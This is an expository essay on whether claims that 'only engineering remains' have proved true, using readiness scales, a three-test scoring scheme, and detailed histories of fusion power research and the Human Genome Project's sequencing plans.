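# How often the claim that "only engineering remains" has proved true in science

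## What the claim means and how to tell whether it held

In October 2023 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wrote that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast number of examples. Interpreting one means examining its internal parts to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers have made the same kind of claim about many other fields, including fusion power, genome sequencing, machine translation and self-driving cars, and enough time has passed in most of them to check whether it held.

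An engineering-only claim is a public statement, by people working on a problem, that its scientific obstacles are gone and the remaining ones are engineering. The question is how often such claims have proved true, and whether anything visible at the time would have distinguished the true claims from the false ones. A good deal of money can depend on the answer, because more staff and more years should get a project to its goal if only engineering remains, but may achieve nothing if a principle is missing.

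### Two kinds of risk

Scientific risk is the chance that an aim fails because nobody yet knows a principle or method for achieving it. A physician in 1850 who wanted to see a broken bone inside a living arm faced this risk. Nobody knew of any radiation that passes through flesh and stops at bone, and better lenses would not have helped.

Engineering risk is the chance that a known method proves too costly, slow or unreliable in practice. An example from *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, a NASA white paper (Mankins, 1998), is a new engine that burns the same propellant as an existing one but produces twice the thrust. Its builders have good reason to think it is possible, but they may still exceed their budget, or the engine may wear out too soon.

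Mankins put the doubled engine at the bottom of a five-step scale of difficulty and gave it a 99 percent chance of success in a normal research effort. The chances on the next three steps are 90, 80 and 50 percent. The top step is for projects that need a fundamental breakthrough in physics or chemistry, with a chance of 10 to 20 percent. These figures are part of how Mankins defined the steps, not measured frequencies. A radio device that may have to work on different physical principles from existing ones is on the third step, and one that certainly will is on the fourth. So on this scale a project can need a change of physical principle without needing a fundamental breakthrough.

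### Why the line blurs

Steam engines worked for more than a century before anybody could explain them properly. Yoshida, introducing a history of thermal science, dates James Watt's engine to 1769 and the French engineer Sadi Carnot's *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* to 1824. Carnot wrote that steam was already working mines, driving ships and spinning cloth, but that the theory of the engines was "very little understood" and people were trying to improve them "almost by chance". Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's book with founding thermodynamics. Shapere writes in *Building on What We Have Learned* that scientists had to develop the concepts of temperature, energy and entropy after the engine appeared, and that some later improvements in technology depended on having those concepts clear.

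Whether only engineering remains depends on the aim. An engine builder who made that claim in 1800 would have been right about pumping water out of mines, even though the science of heat engines did not yet exist, but wrong, or at best lucky, about getting the most work out of a ton of coal. Carnot still had to ask whether the power obtainable from heat has any limit, and his answer began from a new principle, that an engine yields work only as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. A field that cannot explain its own method may still run little scientific risk if its aim is to make something work and it works.

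A more useful distinction is between two kinds of engineering. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti (1990) called design "normal" when the designer knows at the outset how the device works and what its customary features are, and can expect it to do its job. Before the jet engine, someone designing an aircraft engine took for granted pistons, gasoline, a four-stroke cycle, and cylinders arranged radially for air cooling or in straight banks for liquid cooling. The task, often a very demanding one, was to get more power out of less weight and fuel. The pioneers of the turbojet could take almost none of this for granted. Vincenti called their work "radical" design, in which the device is new, its layout and even its workings are largely unknown, and the designer can't presume it will succeed. He acknowledged that the two kinds can't be sharply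 separated, because some designs fall in between.

Most people would say that engineering stood in the way of the turbojet, but the risk was much closer to the physician's than to the doubled engine's. The claim that only engineering remains is reassuring because listeners picture normal design, but it can also be true of a project that still needs years of radical design.

Engineering can still involve discovery. Engineers need detailed knowledge of how particular materials and parts behave under particular conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* points out that they often have to produce it themselves because the sciences do not supply it. If every new finding counted against an engineering-only claim, no such claim could hold. A workable test is whether the device keeps what Vincenti called its operational principle, the way it fulfils its function.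 A piston engine made from a better alloy keeps the principle of the old one, while a turbojet does not. The test is rough because philosophers have no single clear-cut definition of the term.

There is also a reasonable case for optimism once a problem becomes one of engineering. Eric Drexler, in a passage quoted in *Is this a science problem, or an engineering problem?*, observes that scientists look for a single theory that fits every case, whereas engineers need only one design that works. Several possible answers therefore leave a scientist uncertain but give an engineer more freedom. Engineers have less of that freedom when the aim is to describe something that already exists. The builders of a sequencing machine can choose any mechanism, but it must still read the letters of the genome correctly.

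### Where the claim places a project

NASA uses a finer measure than the two-way split. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a scale of seven technology readiness levels in 1974. The agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, and industry also took it up. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle. At level 2, someone has proposed a use for it but has no experimental proof. Level 3 is proof of concept. For example, a propulsion scheme that depends on super-cooled hydrogen reaches level 3 when a laboratory has produced hydrogen in the required state. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. Engineers test components in realistic conditions at level 5 and a prototype at level 6. A prototype operates in space at level 7, the finished system passes its qualification tests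 at level 8, and it has flown a successful mission at level 9.

Saying that only engineering remains places a project at roughly level 3 or 4 on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Aeronautics projects generally pass from fundamental research to systems research at that point, according to Tony Strazisar, a senior technologist quoted in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, though the agency has no firm rule. Some of the most important questions arise in the five or six levels that follow. In the table of criteria in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, scaling first appears at level 5, where the developers must define what it will require, and a hardware prototype has to deal with the critical scaling issues at level 6. For software, the table lists "engineering feasibility fully demonstrated" at level 6. By these criteria, a team with a good laboratory demonstration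 can fairly report that the principle works, but not yet that the engineering is feasible.

A readiness level applies to one technology used for one purpose. The fuel cells that powered the space shuttle were at level 9, but an engineer who proposed a major improvement to them would have started again at level 1. The level also doesn't measure how difficult the remaining steps are, so two projects at level 4 may have very different prospects. Mankins proposed the difficulty scale for this reason, three years after his paper on readiness.

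An engineering-only claim concerns a particular aim, unlike the grander claim that a whole science is nearly complete. The best-known example of the grander claim comes from the physicist Albert Michelson in July 1894. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he thought that most of the "grand underlying principles" were probably in place, and he cited "an eminent physicist" for the view that future truths lay in the sixth decimal place. Millikan (1938), in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, guessed that the words were Lord Kelvin's and recalled that Michelson later "upbraided himself unmercifully" for using them. Michelson didn't promise a device or a date, so his mistake about physics is poor evidence about people who promise both.

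### Three tests and four verdicts

A promise with an aim and a date is something that one can check, and three tests cover most of what matters:

- **No new science:** the project reached its aim without a new principle or method.
- **On time:** it did so within twice the stated time.
- **Same aim:** what it reached was the aim as first promised, and not a smaller or different one.

A claim held if it passes all three tests, held in part if it passes one or two, and failed if it passes none. It is undecided if it is too early to tell.

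Allowing twice the stated time makes room for ordinary engineering delays, which tend to be longer when the technology is less mature. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared planned and actual durations for 28 NASA programs. Programs that began at technology readiness level 4 overran their schedules by 78 percent on average. The average overrun was 57 percent at level 5, about 20 percent at levels 6 and 7, and 7 percent at level 8. Doubling the stated time therefore allows for the average project that starts at the level an engineering-only claim implies, but not for the worst ones. The paper's fitted curves put the largest overrun at each level at about two and a half times the average, so the latest level 4 project would take about three times as long as planned. The sample is small, with about six programs per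 level, all from one agency, but it is enough to show that lateness alone is weak evidence of missing science.

Many claimants give no date, so the second test can't be applied to their claims. The verdict then depends on the other two tests, or stays undecided while the work continues without a result. This favors vague claims, perhaps too much, but the alternative is for critics to impose a deadline the claimant never set.

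To illustrate the scoring, suppose a company announces in 1990 that the science of its new seawater filter is complete and only engineering remains. It promises that within ten years a plant will supply a coastal town with drinking water at the price of river water. Twice the promised time would end in 2010. The table gives four possible outcomes.

| What happens | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
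|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant opens in 2004 with the original filter, and the town gets its water at the promised price | Passes | Passes | Passes | Held |
| The plant opens in 2004 with the original filter, but the water costs three times as much | Passes | Passes | Fails | Held in part |
| The company gives up on filters, learns to freeze the salt out by a new method, and in 2015 opens a plant that serves only a factory | Fails | Fails | Fails | Failed |
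| It is 1999, and the plant is half built | Too early | Too early | Too early | Undecided |

If the company had abandoned the project, the claim would also have failed, since an aim that nobody reaches passes no test. The first column is harder to judge. A tougher plastic in the same filter improves a known method, so it doesn't count against the claim. Freezing does, because it is a different operational principle that nobody at the company had in 1990. Reasonable judges will differ on cases between these two. "Held in part" is also a wide category, covering both a plant that came late but did everything promised and one that came on time but did half, so the pattern of passes is more informative than the verdict alone.

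### Forecasts and claims that accompany a result

The seawater company made a forecast. Other claims accompany a result, as when a team announces that it has solved a problem and presents the solution. The two kinds of claim need different scoring, because only the forecaster risks being wrong about work that hasn't been done yet.

Philosophers have long argued about this difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. Karl Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions. Patrick Maher gave an example with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, then recites the outcomes and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have endorsed the same sequence, but nearly everyone would trust the second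 person more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes rejected the view that prediction itself deserves extra credit. Keynes thought that the time when a hypothesis is proposed adds nothing to its weight, though hypotheses proposed before the data tend to have other good grounds behind them.

Keynes may well be right about hypotheses. But with engineering-only claims, the question is how well researchers can judge how much work remains. The timing of a claim matters a great deal here, because people who already have the result know they succeeded.

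All three tests therefore apply to a forecast, and passing them is some evidence that the forecasters understood what remained. When a claim accompanies a result, the tests of time and new science are uninformative, because the team has already found whatever it needed. The remaining test is whether the team achieved what it announced. If it did, it deserves credit for the achievement but not for foresight.

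Many announcements mix the two. A team shows that a method works on a small scale and adds that the large scale is a matter of engineering. Anthropic did the same in its statement, presenting a result on a small model and looking ahead, without giving a date, to models many times larger.

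## Fusion power: seventy years of claims that the physics was settled

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Physicists have been forecasting fusion power stations since 1955, and several times they said that nothing in basic science stood in the way, but nobody has built one. The forecasts have become a standing joke, which is a little unfair because some of what physicists forecast did happen. Whether that counts as success depends on the goal used to judge it.

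### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

The easiest reaction to use combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium carries a fifth of the energy and the neutron carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma away from the walls, while inertial machines crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

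In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out how good the confinement has to be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give his argument in its modern form. The helium nuclei stay in the plasma and heat it, while the neutrons escape. The plasma loses heat by radiating X-rays and by leaking. The energy confinement time, τ, measures how slowly it leaks: it is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate of loss. A plasma ignites, meaning that it stays hot without outside heating, when the heat from the helium covers both losses:

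n²RE/4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

Here n is the density of nuclei, T the temperature, R a reaction rate that depends only on temperature, E the energy of one helium nucleus, and C a constant for the radiation. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

nτ = 3T/(RE/4 − C√T)

so at any given temperature the product of density and confinement time has to reach a fixed value. This is the Lawson criterion. Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time, which physicists use as a single score for a machine.

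For deuterium and tritium, the lowest triple product that gives ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. (One keV, or kilo-electronvolt, corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees.) Breakeven, where fusion power equals the heating power that the fuel absorbs, requires 4.6 × 10²⁰. Below 4.3 keV a plasma can't ignite however well the machine confines it, because radiation alone exceeds the heating from helium. These figures assume a pure, uniform plasma, and a real one needs more.

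The Joint European Torus (JET), a large magnetic machine near Oxford, produced its best result on 31 October 1997. It generated about 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63, which is short of breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list a density of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic meter, a temperature of 28 keV and a confinement time of 0.51 seconds. Their product is 4.7 × 10²⁰, about a sixth of what ignition takes. That product looks just sufficient for breakeven, but the breakeven figure holds for a temperature half of JET's. At 26 keV, breakeven takes a density times confinement time of 2.5 × 10¹⁹, and JET had 1.7 × 10¹⁹, about two thirds of that. Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn that a higher temperature can't make up for a lower density or a shorter confinement time.

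### Bhabha's two decades

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. He told the delegates that "there is no basic scientific knowledge in our possession today" to show that controlled fusion is impossible, according to the text reprinted by the UN's atomic agency (IAEA, 2008). He called the technological problems "formidable", but noted that Enrico Fermi had started the first nuclear reactor less than fifteen years before. He predicted that within twenty years a method "will be found" for releasing fusion energy under control.

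People remember Bhabha's forecast as an engineering-only claim because he described the difficulty as technological and set a date. But his first statement was only that he knew of no law forbidding fusion, which is far from knowing how to achieve it, and his forecast that a method "will be found" implies that nobody had one. Other physicists noticed this gap. The American Richard Post, quoted in Europhysics News (2008), warned in those years that some colleagues who learned of the difficulties "would not hesitate to pronounce the problem impossible of solution". Bhabha was apparently unmoved. According to an anecdote in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next Geneva conference asked him how long fusion would now take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two."

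How badly Bhabha's 1955 forecast failed depends on what he promised. An IAEA article calls it true "in some sense", because within twenty years researchers had confined plasma at 1 keV in magnetic machines and detected neutrons from it. If the deadline is doubled to 1995, one can also count the American machine TFTR, which released 11 megawatts of controlled fusion power in November 1994. But Bhabha had said that his method would solve the world's energy problem forever, and Time's *The Atomic Future* reported the forecast in 1955 as one of useful electric power by 1975. TFTR didn't meet that aim, because it needed 40 megawatts of heating to produce its 11.

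### ZETA

In January 1958 Harwell announced results from ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that drove a strong electric current through deuterium gas. The current's magnetic field squeezed the gas, in what is called a pinch, and the physicists detected neutrons, as they would expect from fusion. Sir John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that the neutrons came from a controlled fusion reaction. One British newspaper announced "a sun of our own" in a headline that the IAEA booklet reproduces.

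Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Its physicists had found that the neutrons' energy depended on their direction, whereas a uniformly hot gas would emit the same neutrons in every direction. Instabilities in the pinch had accelerated a small number of nuclei into a beam, which produced the neutrons. The Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich, who had seen instabilities produce neutrons in his own group's pinches, was a severe critic of such claims. According to figures compiled by Wurzel and Hsu, ZETA had 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter at 0.09 keV and a confinement time of a ten-thousandth of a second. Its triple product was therefore 9 × 10¹⁴, about three million times too low for ignition.

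Physicists were more cautious by the second Geneva conference, in September 1958. Cockcroft endorsed the view of Peter Thonemann, who led the British work, that breakeven might well take ten years and that nobody would know for at least another ten whether an economic power station was practicable. That timetable was far too hopeful, but neither man claimed that the physics was finished. Edward Teller, the American bomb designer, correctly doubted that fusion would have practical importance before the end of the century. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended as a young man, told the IAEA that the usual figure arose because journalists would not accept "we don't know". Physicists therefore told them "20 years or more", a period over which nobody could predict anything.

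### The physics that came afterwards

Hintz also recalled that in 1958 he and his colleagues had little idea how much basic plasma physics they still had to learn. Plasmas in the machines of the 1960s repeatedly became unstable and escaped their magnetic fields. Even stable plasmas leaked, in nearly every ring-shaped machine, at a rate named after the physicist David Bohm. Bohm's rate rises with temperature and falls only in proportion to the magnetic field, so if it had been a law of nature, a reactor of reasonable size would have been impossible.

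The tokamak offered a way out. In this Soviet design, a current through the plasma and a much stronger field from outside coils together hold the plasma in a ring. In 1968 Artsimovich reported electron temperatures above 10 million degrees, held for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. The rival American machine at Princeton had never passed 1 million degrees or one thousandth of a second, according to Chuyanov's *History of Fusion*. Western physicists doubted the Soviet results, so Artsimovich invited them to Moscow to check, and a British team confirmed the temperature with a laser in 1969.

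Whether the tokamak counts as new science after Bhabha's forecast is debatable. According to Europhysics News, the basics of today's leading concepts were in print by 1958, though without most of the plasma physics. The tokamak surely counts as new science for Bhabha, who said in 1955 that a method had yet to be found, but not for people who made later claims, because its operating principle has stayed the same since.

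Progress after 1968 was fast. The best tokamak triple product rose about 40,000-fold between the Soviet T-3 machine of 1969 and TFTR in 1995, doubling every 1.7 years. But new physics kept turning up. Small eddies in the plasma carried heat out much faster than collisions between particles could explain, and designers still size new machines partly by fitting curves to the performance of old ones. In 1982 physicists at the German tokamak ASDEX found something nobody had predicted: above a certain heating power, the turbulence at the plasma's edge suddenly died down and confinement roughly doubled. The improved state came with edge bursts, in which the plasma throws out part of its heat in less than a millisecond. Existing tokamaks survive these bursts, but a reactor's wall might not, and the designers of ITER, the large international tokamak in southern France, later added magnet coils inside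 the vessel to suppress them.

The tokamak record for the triple product still dates from the mid-1990s, and JET has held the record for gain since 1997. There is a good case that lack of money caused this delay. In 1976 the US government drew up a fusion plan with several levels of spending, and actual budgets soon fell below the lowest level expected to lead to a reactor. A bigger machine would probably have reached breakeven long ago, so the delay since the 1990s is weak evidence of missing physics. Lack of money doesn't explain why the forecasts of the 1950s failed, though, because the forecasters had no machine that would have worked at any price.

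### The National Ignition Facility

The first machine to pass breakeven was the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which uses inertial confinement. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which emits X-rays that blast the surface off a capsule of fuel and drive the rest inward. If the center gets hot enough, helium from the first reactions heats the surrounding fuel and the burn spreads.

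Simulations at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, predicted that this would work, and the laboratory planned to finish its ignition campaign by September 2012. Outsiders took the schedule seriously. The European fusion programme's newsletter, EFDA's *Fusion News* (December 2008), forecast the first deuterium-tritium experiments for 2010 and fusion yields of 10 to 20 times the laser energy a few years later.

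The campaign ended on time without ignition. Its best shots yielded a few thousand joules from well over a million joules of laser light. The capsules imploded unevenly, small flaws on their surfaces grew until cold material mixed into the hot center, and the laser light scattered inside the can in ways the simulations had not captured. Over the next decade, the researchers reshaped the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, changed the capsule from plastic to diamond, thinned the tube that fills it, and made the can and capsule rounder and smoother.

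| Shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.44 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

Between February and August 2021 the yield rose almost eightfold with the same laser energy, because the center of the fuel had become hot enough to heat itself. Near that threshold, small improvements and small errors both have very large effects. By April 2025 eight shots had exceeded breakeven, but the gain had not risen steadily. For example, it fell from 1.89 in July 2023 to 1.26 that October.

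None of this is net electricity. The gain compares fusion energy with the laser light that reaches the target, and making the light is very inefficient. Wurzel and Hsu give a formula for the electricity a plant could sell, as a multiple of what it feeds back into its own heating system:

net output = (efficiency of generation) × (efficiency of heating) × (gain + 1) − 1

Wurzel and Hsu assume efficiencies of 0.4 for generating electricity and 0.1 for a good future laser. At the gain of 4.13 that NIF reached in April 2025, this gives 0.4 × 0.1 × 5.13 − 1, or about −0.8, so the plant would recover only a fifth of the electricity it used. It would need a gain of 24 just to run its own lasers, and Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need about 100. NIF's lasers are much less efficient than the assumed one and draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A plant would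 also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day. Magnetic machines heat their fuel far more efficiently, so a gain of about 20 might be enough for them.

### Lidsky's objection

Lawrence Lidsky, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering who had spent his career on fusion, argued in 1983 that solving all these problems might still produce a power plant nobody would buy. In "The Trouble with Fusion", an article in *Technology Review*, he did not dispute that physicists would make the reaction work, but saw a difficulty in what it produces. Four fifths of the energy from deuterium and tritium comes out as fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it too radioactive for people to go in and repair. All the heat has to leave through the wall around the plasma, which limits how much power a given volume can supply. A fusion reactor would therefore be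 much bigger than a fission reactor of the same output, and more complicated, expensive and likely to break down. Teller had made a shorter version of the argument in Geneva in 1958, warning that radiation damage and other difficulties could make the energy too costly to exploit.

Lidsky wanted research to turn to fuels that release few or no neutrons. Fusion power is much harder to achieve with these fuels. By Wurzel and Hsu's calculation, deuterium with helium-3 needs a triple product about 18 times higher than deuterium with tritium does, at a temperature of 68 keV. Hydrogen with boron, which is cleaner still, doesn't even reach breakeven in their simple model. So after nearly finishing the science for one fuel, the field would have to return to physics research for another to get a plant that utilities want.

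Builders of compact machines use stronger magnets instead. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field gives about sixteen times the power from the same volume. MIT's small Alcator C-Mod tokamak pursued this approach until it closed in 2016. On its last day, it held plasma at more than fifteen times the density of JET's best pulse, though at less than a tenth of the temperature. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the MIT group, combines the approach with newer superconducting tape that tolerates far stronger fields. In *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, Graziano (2026) credits that last day with helping to set the company's direction.

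Stronger magnets resolve the complaint about size but worsen the one about neutrons, because more power from a smaller machine means more neutrons through each square meter of wall. CFS therefore designed its ARC power plant so that the inner vessel would be replaced regularly. That may be workable, but the cost depends on how long each vessel lasts, which nobody has measured.

### Neutrons and tritium

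Fast neutrons knock atoms in a metal out of place, and at fusion energies they also create helium inside the metal, which makes it swell and turn brittle. Engineers measure the damage by the number of times the average atom has been displaced. ITER's wall should undergo at most about three displacements per atom in its lifetime, while a power plant's wall could reach that within months. Fission reactors can produce the displacements but create much less helium in most steels, so they are an imperfect test. Engineers in Spain are building a dedicated neutron source, IFMIF-DONES, to test small samples under conditions closer to those in a fusion power plant. Until such data exist, anyone who claims that only engineering remains is assuming that a suitable material exists.

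Fusion plants that burn tritium must make their own. Tritium decays with a half-life of about twelve years, so little exists in nature, and a plant that releases one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of it a year. The world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian fission reactors, is a few tens of kilograms. A plant can make tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so if even a few neutrons are lost, the plant uses tritium faster than it makes it. To make up for the losses, designers add beryllium or lead, which can emit two neutrons after absorbing one, and calculate that a plant can then make slightly more tritium than it burns. The nuclear reactions are well known, but no fusion machine has ever bred its own fuel.

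### Where the machines stand in late 2026

ITER's mission is a gain of 10. Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, reported for the news agency Xinhua that engineers lowered the seventh of its nine main modules into place on 25 and 26 November, with about five centimeters to spare on either side. They expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and will then weld the ring shut. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth module was almost six months ahead of a revised schedule. When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. Wurzel and Hsu now list deuterium-tritium results for 2039.

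SPARC, the CFS demonstration machine in Massachusetts, should reach a triple product similar to ITER's at a fraction of the size, with four times the density and about a fifth of the confinement time. In 2021 the company expected net fusion energy in 2025. Wurzel and Hsu's later list gives the date as 2027. In August 2026 Shankland wrote on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that only one machine had achieved net fusion energy and that SPARC would be next. Investors seem to agree, as the company raised another billion dollars that month (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

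Commonwealth Fusion Systems has also come close to saying that the physics of a full power plant is settled. In June 2026 it announced five peer-reviewed papers "validating the physics" of ARC, its planned plant (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). These calculations are useful, but they extrapolate from existing experiments. In JET's best pulse, helium from fusion supplied about a tenth of the plasma's heating. At a gain of 10 it would supply two thirds, and the plasma would largely control its own temperature. No magnetic fusion machine has run in that state, and previous advances in tokamaks brought surprises.

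Published measurements put other private companies further from the goal. Many of them chose less proven designs in the hope of a cheaper plant. The best triple products in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation of August 2025 are 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for Britain's Tokamak Energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for Zap Energy and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ for TAE Technologies, roughly 460 to 13,000 times below the ignition minimum. When Canada's General Fusion compressed a plasma with explosives, the density rose steeply, but the ion temperature rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts because the electrons lost their heat in less than half the time the compression took. Helion, an American company, made the boldest promise in 2023, when it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

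### The scores

The table shows how the main claims fare on the tests of new science, time and aim. Hintz made the most sweeping claim when he told the IAEA in 2008 that fusion was "no longer mainly a problem of physics or technology" but a psychological and political one.

| Claim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion as an energy source within 20 years | Fails | Fails | Fails | Failed |
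| Harwell, January 1958: ZETA has produced controlled fusion | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails | Failed |
| Livermore: ignition at NIF by 2012 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Held in part |
| Hintz, 2008: physics and technology no longer the main problem | Too early | No date | Too early | Undecided |
| CFS, 2021: net fusion energy from SPARC in 2025 | Too early | Open until 2029 | Too early | Undecided |
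| Helion, 2023: electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Too early | Open until 2033 | Too early | Undecided |
| CFS, 2026: physics of the ARC plant validated | Too early | No date | Too early | Undecided |

The NIF verdict is the most open to dispute. The campaign began in 2006 and missed the limit of twice its planned length, which ended in 2018, four years before the successful shot. It kept its original aim, as a National Academies review had defined ignition in 1997 as more fusion energy out than laser energy in. It passes the test on new science because its operational principle stayed the same from the first design to the 2022 shot. A stricter judge could point out that the simulations had been wrong about how the capsules would behave, and that finding out why took ten years of experiments. On that view, the claim passes only one test, and NIF's builders had the right machine but didn't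 understand it well enough to know when it would work.

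## Genome sequencing: a claim that largely held

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism, and sequencing it means finding the order of the four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, along the molecule. A human genome has about three billion of these letters. When biologists first proposed to read them all, in 1985, they already had a method that had worked on whole viral genomes, so they were well ahead of the fusion physicists of 1955. But the method was slow, and by 1988 the longest stretch of human DNA anyone had read was 150,000 letters, a twenty-thousandth of the total.

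### What the planners promised

The first serious proposal to sequence the human genome came from Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz. Cook-Deegan recounts in *The Human Genome Project* that Sinsheimer wanted a grand project that might win back a $36 million gift meant for a telescope, and invited experts to a workshop in May 1985. A year later Walter Gilbert, co-inventor of one of the two sequencing methods then in use, told a meeting of biologists that sequencing it would take 30,000 person-years and cost about $3 billion, at a dollar a letter.

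*Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council report, set out the plan that won over most biologists. The committee found that a skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 letters of DNA a year at $1 to $2 each, so sequencing the human genome alone would cost at least $3 billion with existing methods. It recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, also a total of $3 billion, but this money had to cover maps, new machines and the genomes of other species too. The plan therefore depended on sequencing becoming much cheaper. The committee imagined three five-year periods, with the scale of the work growing fivefold from one period to the next at the same annual cost. By 2000 the laboratories together were to read a billion letters a year.

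The National Research Council's committee was more cautious than the usual summary, which is that existing chemistry only had to become cheaper and faster. It wrote that the necessary capabilities "do not yet exist", though it thought the way to develop them was clear in outline, and it advised against large-scale sequencing until they did. It also left open whether to automate existing techniques or invent new ones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987) called for current methods to speed up "by orders of magnitude" and encouraged radical new ones. Still, the Council's committee described reading DNA as ideally "an exercise of production, not of research". It's fair to treat the plan as an engineering-only claim, and an unusually good one, because it gave the size of the engineering problem.

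### What the opponents said

David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated that the job would take 100 years, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. Time's *The Gene Hunt* quoted him as saying of the project, "I shiver at the thought." Gilbert had also guessed 100 years if nobody made a special effort, so the two men disagreed less about the technology of the day than about how fast it could improve.

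Most opponents doubted that the sequence was worth having, or feared that the project would take money from their own research. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at MIT, objected that very little of the genome codes for proteins. The biochemist Martin Rechsteiner wrote to colleagues across the United States calling the project "a waste of national resources". At a Senate hearing in July 1990, the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway through their usual work. The geneticist David Botstein warned in 1986 that biologists might become "indentured" to a mindless task, but he then joined the National Research Council's committee and helped write its plan. Baltimore also came to support the project.

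The committee had a good answer to Weinberg's objection. It accepted that at most 5 percent of the genome coded for proteins, but expected that once sequencing was cheap, picking out that part first would take more work than sequencing everything. It also expected the rest of the genome to contain undiscovered sequences that control genes, and it was right.

None of these objections was that sequencing the genome required an undiscovered principle. Baltimore's was the closest to a technical objection, and his estimate would have been about right if sequencing had stayed as slow as it was in 1985.

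### Shotgun sequencing

The standard method came from the British biochemist Frederick Sanger, who published it in 1977. An enzyme copies a strand of DNA in a solution that contains a few defective letters, which stop the copying wherever they land. Defective A's produce a set of copies, with some ending at each A in the strand, and the chemist does the same for C, G and T. An electric field then pulls the copies through a gel, where shorter ones travel farther, and the order of the endings gives the sequence. In 1988 a gel could separate only 250 to 500 letters at a time.

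To read anything longer, biologists use shotgun sequencing:

1. They take many copies of the DNA and break them at random, so that different copies break in different places.
2. They insert each fragment into bacteria, which multiply it.
3. They read a few hundred letters from the end of each fragment.
4. A computer looks for reads that overlap and joins them into longer stretches, called contigs.
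5. Technicians return to the gaps and doubtful places and read them individually, which biologists call finishing.

The mathematicians Eric Lander and Michael Waterman worked out in 1988 how many reads this takes. With N reads of length L from a genome of length G, the coverage, or the number of times that the average letter gets read, is

c = NL/G

A gap follows a read if no other read starts within its length. Any one read starts there with probability L/G, so the chance that all of them miss is about (1 − L/G)^N, which is close to e^(−c). Multiplying by the number of reads gives

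expected gaps ≈ N × e^(−c)

For a genome of 3 billion letters and reads of 500 letters, eightfold coverage takes 48 million reads. Since e^(−8) is about 0.000335, the formula gives about 16,000 gaps. These average about 63 letters and together leave only about a million letters unread, or 0.03 percent of the genome. Half as many reads would leave about 440,000 gaps, 27 times as many.

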